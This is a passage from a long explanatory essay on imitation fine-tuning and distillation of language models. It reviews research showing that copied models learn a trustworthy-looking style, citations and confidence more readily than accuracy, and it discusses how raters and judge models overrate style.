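# Imitation fine-tuning and the difference between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

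## What does imitation fine-tuning teach, and what would count as substance?

Imitation fine-tuning trains a language model on answers that someone else wrote, usually a stronger model. Developers use it because it is cheap and because a modest number of good answers can turn a raw text predictor into something that behaves like an assistant. Those answers often cite sources, admit doubt, present their points in order and check their own work, and readers take these habits as signs that the content deserves trust. The signs are usually reliable when the author is a careful human, who has normally consulted the sources they cite. Critics of imitation fine-tuning claim that a model can learn the habits without learning whatever made them informative in the original answers. Whether they are right depends on what the training rewards and on what we would accept as evidence that the model learned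 more than the habits.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, divides training into three stages. Pre-training teaches language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a particular domain, such as medicine or a company's internal documents. Post-training brings out desired behaviour, such as following instructions. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

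Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. Developers collect pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it gives each answer a higher probability, token by token. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is the summed negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

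Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for that token. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and adds a lot if that probability is close to 0.

Imitation fine-tuning uses this same loss. The only difference is that a teacher model wrote $y$; the model being trained is called the student. The sum usually runs over only the teacher's words, not the user's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), where they trained small models to copy ChatGPT.

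### One sentence ending in "[3]"

Suppose a teacher model receives the question "When did the bridge open?" and five numbered passages. The third passage gives the date, and the teacher writes "The bridge opened in 1931 [3]." The developer saves the question and the answer but not the passages, which can easily happen when the answers come from someone else's chat service.

The student now trains on that pair. Suppose it gives the marker "[3]" a probability of 0.05 after "1931". That position adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Further training raises the probability to 0.90 and cuts that contribution to about 0.1, so the training has worked as measured by the loss. Thinking Machines notes that training pushes the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write it, so a marker that the student had no basis for predicting gets one of the strongest pushes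 in the sentence.

The teacher's answer depended on the passages, but the loss is calculated only from the question, the answer and the student's own probabilities. If a second teacher had written the same sentence on a hunch, without looking at the passages, the loss and the parameter update would be the same, and so would the resulting student. The loss therefore rewards writing "[3]" whether or not anyone read the passages. From many such pairs, the student can learn that factual sentences end in a bracketed number, and perhaps that small numbers are more common than large ones. Copying the date teaches it the habit of naming a year, so it guesses when asked about another bridge it doesn't know.

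The data is partly at fault. If the developer had kept the passages in the prompt, the student could have lowered its loss by reading them to choose the right citation marker. But it could also have lowered its loss more crudely, by citing whichever passage shared the most words with the sentence. Reading would achieve a lower loss than word-matching only on examples where the two methods produce different markers.

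### Other ways of learning from a teacher

The word "distillation" now covers most kinds of training on a stronger model's output. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how the term widened from matching a teacher's probabilities to training on pairs of prompts and answers. Each method would treat the bridge question differently.

Classical distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which studied systems that sort inputs into classes. The student learned from all the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For example, the teacher might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and those ratios show how the teacher generalises. Because such small probabilities hardly affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues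 divided the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution and gives the ratios more influence on training.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. In a further run, the small network's training examples included no 3s. After one correction to how readily it answered "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. So a model can gain real ability by copying another, at least when it is trained on the other model's probabilities.

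For language models, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the same idea as a loss at each position:

$$\ell_t = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for each candidate token $a$. If $q$ puts all its weight on the token that the teacher actually wrote, this turns back into the SFT loss. In the bridge example $q$ might put 0.8 on "[3]" and 0.2 on "[5]", because the fifth passage also mentions the date. The student would then learn more about the teacher's preferences, and still nothing about the passages.

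Users of a commercial chat service normally cannot see these probabilities and have to work from text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) described this procedure for machine translation: train a teacher, generate outputs from it, then train the student on those outputs with the ordinary loss. Thinking Machines points out that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective in the end. But a student trained only on text learns less from each example, so it needs more of them.

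In both methods the student is trained on text that the teacher wrote, but then has to continue its own text. An early mistake can lead it into situations that no training example covered. In the classic worst case, described by Song and Zheng, a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path can grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. Thinking Machines compares this kind of learning to studying chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays from board positions that a novice will rarely reach.

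On-policy distillation deals with the problem by having the student write the text while the teacher assigns a probability to each token. According to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which compares the two approaches, they differ only in which model writes the training text. If the student wrongly wrote "[2]" after the bridge's date, a teacher with access to the passages would penalise that marker by giving it a low probability. This would train the student not to write "[2]" there, but it would still have no way to choose a better marker next time because it has no passages.

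An answer can also agree with the teacher's predictions and still be false. Thinking Machines gives the example of a student model that treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong but barely penalise the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the earlier text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no text from a teacher. The student makes its own attempts, and a checker rewards those whose final answer is correct. The reward is based directly on substance, but it provides little information because each attempt gets a single score, however long it is. In the bridge example, the checker would reward "1931". Answers with "[3]", "[2]" or no marker would score the same unless someone had built a test for citations into the checker.

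### From Alpaca to 2026

Imitation became popular in the spring of 2023, when two academic projects suggested that it could be done cheaply. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600. Five of them compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Weeks later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported a 13-billion-parameter model trained for around $300 on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-4, acting as judge on 80 questions, gave it 92% of ChatGPT's total score, though LMSYS called the evaluation "non-scientific". The Alpaca write-up already reported some warning signs. Alpaca had copied even the length of text-davinci-003's answers, which were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. It also often invented facts, even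 compared with text-davinci-003, and in one well-written sentence it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

By 2026 distillation is ordinary industrial practice. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Anthropic also accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found the practice in mainstream industrial use. Developers also combine the methods. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes training separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merging them into a single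 model by on-policy distillation. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the two teachers is an "alignment expert" trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Developers therefore now deliberately distil trustworthy-looking behaviour, among other things.

### Form and substance

Below, "form" means a visible sign of trustworthiness, such as a citation or a caveat. "Substance" means the link between that sign and what the model knows, read or checked. This link differs between behaviours, as does the observation that would reveal it.

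| Behaviour | Form | Substance | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing | A bracketed number, title or link | The source exists, backs the sentence, and shaped it | Open the source and read it; then alter it and see whether the answer changes |
| Caveating or abstaining | "I'm not certain", "I don't know" | Doubt appears where the model lacks the knowledge, and only there | Ask each question many times and see whether the caveats fall on the ones it gets wrong |
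| Confident, well-ordered presentation | An assured tone, headings, a closing summary | The statements are correct, and the tone is firmer where they are | Score the statements against an answer key, ignoring the layout |
| Checking one's work | "Let me verify that" | A check that can find an error and change the result | Plant an error earlier in the working and see whether the model repairs it |

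Citations need the finest distinctions. Citation existence asks whether the cited work or page is real. Citation support asks whether it backs the sentence, and citation faithfulness asks whether the model relied on it when writing the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful when the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Their example is a model that writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the fact from the document. Or it may have known the fact already and looked for a suitable document afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same to the letter. (Usage varies between authors: *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research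 Agents* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for what is here called support.)

The levels can also change independently. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested AI agents that search the web and write reports, found that deeper searching made the cited claims less accurate while surface measures of citation quality held steady.

An experimenter has to change the sources to test whether a citation is faithful, because the text alone can't settle it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited an article on Heath Ledger. They then pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. When a citation moves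 like this, the model was choosing the source by its wording. A citation that stays put is less conclusive, because a model could know the answer, pick the best-looking passage afterwards and still pass the test. The result shows a gap between form and substance, but it doesn't show that imitation caused the gap, because the model had been through several kinds of training.

If a cited source is real and supports the claim, a reader who can check it has the evidence whether or not the citation is faithful. But Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law or medicine are complex enough to make checking hard, and that a reader who cannot check is trusting the citation as a record of how the answer came about. A post-rationalised citation misleads that reader even when it is correct.

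Stated confidence is easier to test, because it can be compared with how often the model is right. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define $\mu(x)$ as the probability that a model answers question $x$ correctly when it works from the question alone. The model is calibrated if the confidence it states for $x$ equals $\mu(x)$ on average. They estimate $\mu(x)$ by sampling several answers and calculating the fraction that are correct. Their overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 31.0% of their science questions correctly and stated a mean confidence of 89.7%, a gap of 58.7 points. A gap of zero would not be enough, because a model with the same accuracy could achieve it by stating 31% confidence on every question, which wouldn't help users tell which answers to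 believe.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the closest published counterpart to the bridge example. In the training they study, the teacher works "open-book", with a solution or demonstration in view, while the student must work "closed-book". The evidence in view justifies the teacher's certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty without that evidence.

### Two versions of the claim

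The strong version of the claim is that imitation fine-tuning teaches only form. One clear case of a student gaining knowledge or skill from a teacher's text would refute this, and the study people most often quote in support of the claim contains one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that their models had copied ChatGPT's style but not its factuality, yet a student they trained narrowly on encyclopaedia-type questions became much more accurate on such questions.

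The weak version of the claim is that imitation passes on form more readily than substance, and that the difference is hard to see. The training loss gives some reason to expect the first part. If all 50,000 answers in a training set share the same tone and layout, the student is trained on that tone and layout 50,000 times, while a particular fact may appear only once. The second part depends on the reader and could be false even if the first is true, since an expert with time to check might easily spot a difference that a hurried reader would miss.

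Testing either version requires comparing the same base model with and without the imitation training, and measuring form and substance separately. Much of the evidence on citations comes instead from commercial systems that combine SFT, reinforcement learning and web search. A high rate of bad citations is a reason to distrust such a system's citations, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused them.

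## What did the models that copied ChatGPT learn, and why did raters overrate them?

When Gudibande and colleagues published their study in May 2023, the evidence that cheap copies of ChatGPT worked well came mostly from side-by-side comparisons, in which a person or GPT-4 read two answers and picked the better one. Alpaca and Vicuna had done well in these comparisons, and many people in the technology industry had concluded that commercial models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own copies and tested them both in side-by-side comparisons and on benchmarks with answer keys. The copies did about as well as ChatGPT in the comparisons. On the benchmarks, the copies trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

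### Broad and narrow copying

The base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Gudibande and colleagues assembled a broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, from ChatGPT output already on the web: about 50,000 conversations from the sharing site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests, 31% asked for a piece of text, 16% asked general questions and 16% involved code.

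They built the narrow dataset, NQ-Synthetic, to resemble a single benchmark, Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge of the kind found in Wikipedia and has answers a few words long. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark (one asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, which is Zazu), showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more like them, which produced 6,000 new pairs. Both datasets therefore came from ChatGPT, but NQ-Synthetic covered a narrower range of material.

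The researchers recruited 71 crowd workers to compare answers to 255 prompts that the models had not trained on. For each prompt, workers saw two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a copy, and either chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT won outright about 30% of the time. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. In both sets of ratings, a larger base model scored higher, but adding more imitation data soon stopped helping.

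### Style improved and accuracy didn't

Gudibande and colleagues measured style by comparing each copy's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT doesn't write the same answer twice, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling for how closely any copy could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
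|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as classified by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copy matched ChatGPT's tone after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data. It took longer to learn when to use lists, but by 150 million tokens its responses matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as consistently as two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt matched each other.

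Accuracy on Natural Questions, however, fell after training on the broad data. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion model from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow data instead raised the smaller model to 22 and the larger one to 27, which closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The broad data also didn't improve scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, or on HumanEval, a programming test. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this is because ChatGPT had gained far more knowledge from the web than LLaMA had, and an imitation dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data could not make up the difference.

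Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the key exactly, so a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose points on facts it has retained. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the fall in scores came from this sort of tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The narrow copy was trained on six thousand short answers, which can have covered only a small part of the test, so some of its rise to 27 probably came from learning to put facts LLaMA already had into the expected form. This fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use the knowledge it already has. They add that copying a better-informed model may teach it to guess. The narrow copy did gain a useful ability from ChatGPT's text, but its score is weak evidence that it also learned thousands of new facts.

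One pair of answers shows why raters could miss the copy's errors. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training a system by reward. REINFORCE adjusts behaviour according to the total reward that followed, which makes its updates noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a second component, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT explained this more or less correctly. The copy's answer had the same structure, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a last paragraph beginning "Overall". But it said that standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action, and the other items on its list were also wrong. A reader would have to know the subject already to notice these errors.

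Imitation also made the models less toxic. When Gudibande and colleagues gave them openings meant to elicit offensive text, the copies produced less of it than the base models did, and they had learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. Copying works well here because the harm in a toxic answer lies largely in its wording, so a model that learns different wording has learned most of what the developer wanted. But an authoritative tone is useful to a reader only if the statements are true, which the wording can't guarantee. The style measures covered layout, length, vocabulary and tone but not citations or caveats, so extending the result to those signs is an inference.

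### Were the raters wrong?

The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different prompts, so the 70% can be read more charitably. Gudibande and colleagues removed the coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably review them. Many of the requests in their source data called for writing or brainstorming, where staying on task and writing fluently matter a lot, so rating a copy's story equal to ChatGPT's might be fair. The base models often failed to follow instructions and the copies usually followed them, so the improvement raters saw was partly real.

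The claim that raters overrated the imitation models applies to factual answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that workers without expertise or plenty of time can easily mistake a confident answer for a correct one. Testing this requires answers with known errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate machine-written answers that were deliberately flawed. They reported that the ratings were biased and penalized factual errors too little.

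Later data suggest that education alone doesn't remove the preference for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from the votes of people using a chat application, 88.6% of whom had a college degree. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of more careful thought, but allows that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

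### Automated judges

Developers increasingly leave these comparisons to a judge model, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of this kind that compares each model with a fixed version of GPT-4 on 500 questions. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on five qualities. Averaged over four judge models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness.

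Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same judge gave all the scores and may have raised the style score of an answer it favoured for some other reason. The qualities also overlap, as Feuer and colleagues acknowledge. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They took the answers of the highest-scoring model they had tested and damaged them in different ways. In one version they changed a single important fact in each answer, for example by turning a condition that always held into one that never did. In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, under instructions to leave the factual claims alone. The false facts lowered the model's score by 13%, while the sarcasm lowered it by 96%. Just compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. The sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error was in one place, so the two changes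 weren't equal in size, but someone who acted on the altered fact would still be worse off with the polite version.

Training a model on a preference like this can also widen the gap between how good it looks and how much it knows, even without copying a teacher's answers. Feuer and colleagues took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, and its safety score improved by five points, but its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

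Newer judges have the same weakness, at least for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the models, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly favoured the markdown, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it for between 73% and 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough that readability alone probably doesn't explain the judges' preference. The better-known tendency to favour whichever answer comes first had almost vanished, so developers can apparently reduce some of these biases.

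Invented references can have a similar effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests fifteen automated judges for many biases, cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both language models and people.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

The operators of public leaderboards have tried to remove the effect of style statistically. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength $\beta$ and estimates those strengths from the votes. In August 2024 its operators announced a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out the method. They add terms for style to the probability that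 model A beats model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The vector $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each difference goes with winning votes. The length difference is relative:

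$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

With this scaling, the difference between 520 and 500 tokens is about 0.02, while the difference between 40 and 20 is 0.33. Once the regression accounts for the effect of style on wins, $\beta$ should be closer to the model's strength on content.

In the corrected ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. Scale AI applied a similar correction a year later, and adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. The original site, now called Arena, has since extended the method to tone and emoji. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, moved up once the regression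 accounted for tone.

These corrections are based on observed votes, and they can remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they explain more, and the regression may attribute some of that quality to style. It also counts tokens and headings without measuring whether an answer is true. Applying it to the crowd workers' votes on the copies would have removed any advantage the actor-critic answer got from its list, but not any it got from sounding right.

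Citations have been harder to handle. According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes on search-equipped models differently, so Arena would not apply the style correction to the search leaderboard by default while it studied the matter.

### Do citations raise trust when they support nothing?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment on how citations affect trust. Each of 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, cut to three sentences at most. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some, the citations were web pages that a search engine had returned for the answer, and for others they were pages left over from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant citations were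 added after the answers were written and played no part in producing them, and participants had no way to tell.

Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for demographics, having citations added 0.39 points, and having random ones subtracted 0.27. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly, because the net gain is about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale and each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09. A safer conclusion is that irrelevant citations lost most of the benefit and didn't make an answer look worse than one with no citations.

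The participants' behaviour is more worrying than their ratings. Hovering over a citation's number displayed the web address, and the researchers counted even that as a check. Participants checked citations in just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubt led them to look. When someone had checked an answer's random citations, average trust was 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the average for answers without citations. But finding an irrelevant source had no measurable effect on people's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

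Votes from real use point to a stronger effect. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that could search the web, and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. For roughly 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim attached to it. The coefficient for preference was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In the Bradley–Terry equation, a one-unit difference in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57% if the two answers were otherwise equal. Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with preference. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these findings are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations might also have been more thorough in other ways.

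Expert readers seem to do better. *SciArena* (2025) gathered votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. Supporting citations again went with winning, but irrelevant ones counted against an answer, and the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong as in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. The researchers who voted slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but slightly disliked answers with more citations overall. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral training penalised answers whose numbered markers didn't match the reference list. They could also open the sources and were judging questions in their own fields, whereas Search Arena users asked about any topic, often because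 they didn't know the answer.

Automated judges are usually given only the text. Hou and colleagues tested four open models on the same 169 pairs and found no comparably strong penalty for mismatched citations. When they deliberately gave the sources wrong years or scrambled the words in their titles, all four judges became less likely to choose the answer. When they instead swapped the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, preference for the answer fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and the change was significant for only two of the judges. Such a judge would have little reason to reject an invented citation with a plausible title and year. Hou and colleagues recommend letting judges open the cited documents, as the human annotators could.

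These experiments don't isolate the effect of imitation, but they make it more plausible that ordinary readers and automated judges would miss the failure Gudibande and colleagues described. The same goes for systems that cite sources, which the 2023 copies were not built to do.

### What the 2023 study can't settle

Gudibande and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate its lead over the copies. They used simple methods to collect their data. They also used ChatGPT only as a source of text to copy, although a developer could have it score the imitating model's own outputs and train on those scores.

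The student models were also weak by current standards, and their datasets were small, with at most 150 million tokens. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of collecting would total 8 billion tokens at a modest 500 each, over fifty times as many. The study doesn't rule out success at that scale. It concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous dataset, more varied and of higher quality than any then available, and left open whether anyone could or should build one. It also didn't test students trained on long worked reasoning, which later distillation projects have used with much better results.

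Feuer and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning on more data doesn't always leave benchmark scores flat. They compared versions of Llama 3 8B that different developers had fine-tuned on public datasets, some with several million examples. Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with the largest gains in instruction following. Broad datasets also generally beat narrow ones, even on the subjects the narrow ones covered, the reverse of the 2023 result on Natural Questions. The datasets differed in more than size, and not all of them were copied from a stronger model, so this isn't a repeat of the earlier experiment. But it suggests that the broad copies' failure to improve depended on the base model and the data.

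How far an imitation model's confident tone can be trusted depends on its base model. In the 2023 experiments, a larger base model improved accuracy much more than extra imitation data did, and Gudibande and colleagues were pessimistic only about cases where the student starts far behind the teacher. A student that already has most of its teacher's knowledge could adopt the teacher's confident tone and usually be right. The trouble arises when the teacher's answer contains information the student lacks.

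## Why does copying a better-informed teacher lead a model to guess?

If a teacher's answer depends on a fact the student lacks, the student can't recall the answer, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Between 2021 and 2023, three researchers argued that this trains a model to guess. Later experiments show fairly convincingly that the labels on unfamiliar examples determine what a model does when it has no answer. But they also show that short training runs avoid most of the damage that unfamiliar facts do to the rest of a model's knowledge, and that much of this damage probably has a different cause.

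### The argument from hidden information

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made the argument before ChatGPT existed. Behaviour cloning is an older name for supervised training on an expert's demonstrations. Gao imagines an expert who knows more than the model and so rarely needs to ask a question. A model that copies the expert will ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. It then has to fill in whatever the expert knew. If $h$ is the information hidden from the model and $x$ is what the expert does, the model learns

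$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's own prior and then acting as if it had observed that value. In the bridge example, $h$ is the date in the passage, and the student states its guess as flatly as a teacher who had just read it. Gao's main worry was that this failure is silent, because nothing in the output marks the guess. (Zhang, Peng and colleagues have since proved a related result, that a student cannot properly copy a teacher's certainty without the teacher's evidence.)

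Copying also causes problems when the model knows more than its demonstrator. The model will collect information it doesn't need and then discard it, so its decisions are as poor as the demonstrator's. The mismatch can be in skill as well as knowledge. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. In Schulman's picture, pre-training stores a graph of facts in the network, and fine-tuning teaches a function that reads from the graph. Training on "What is the genre of Star Wars?" teaches the model to output a fact it already has. But suppose the training data includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the graph doesn't contain "Solo". Even though the label is correct, the model then learns to give a name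 when it doesn't know one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca-style models, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more (state false things fluently).

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, put Schulman's point as a dilemma. When the student is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but helps little with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge, which excludes writing a story or summarising a text in the prompt, where the model can see what it needs. Goldberg also expected models that copy GPT to make a second kind of error, abstaining on questions that they could answer but GPT could not.

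Readers raised two good objections under Goldberg's post. One was that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so it might add the missing fact instead of teaching the model to guess. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than after further reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this result held only for the largest model. Nobody in the thread could point to a controlled experiment.

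### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction about what a model will output. On familiar examples, the base model already has useful associations between questions and answers, and fine-tuning can build on them. On unfamiliar examples it has few, but it can still reduce its total loss by giving the same distribution of responses to all of them:

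$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P(y)$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so the guess, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess", is the same for every question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each response in proportion to how often it appears among the unfamiliar targets. If response $y$ is the target of $n_y$ out of $N$ unfamiliar examples, the total loss is $-\sum_y n_y \ln P(y)$, which is lowest when $P(y) = n_y / N$. Suppose the targets on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. If the student guesses evenly among A, B, C and D, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, per question. It can halve that to ln 2, or about 0.69, by guessing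 evenly between B and C, without learning the answer to any question.

Kang and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B with exam questions from MMLU. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave its correct answer a low probability, and they built two training sets that were each half familiar and half unfamiliar. One set had targets spread evenly over the four answer letters, while the other had only B and C as targets for its unfamiliar questions. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even four-way split and the second's towards half B and half C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how each model answered unfamiliar questions.

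A second test used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three students:

- The always-answer student saw the correct answer to every question.
- The matched student saw correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
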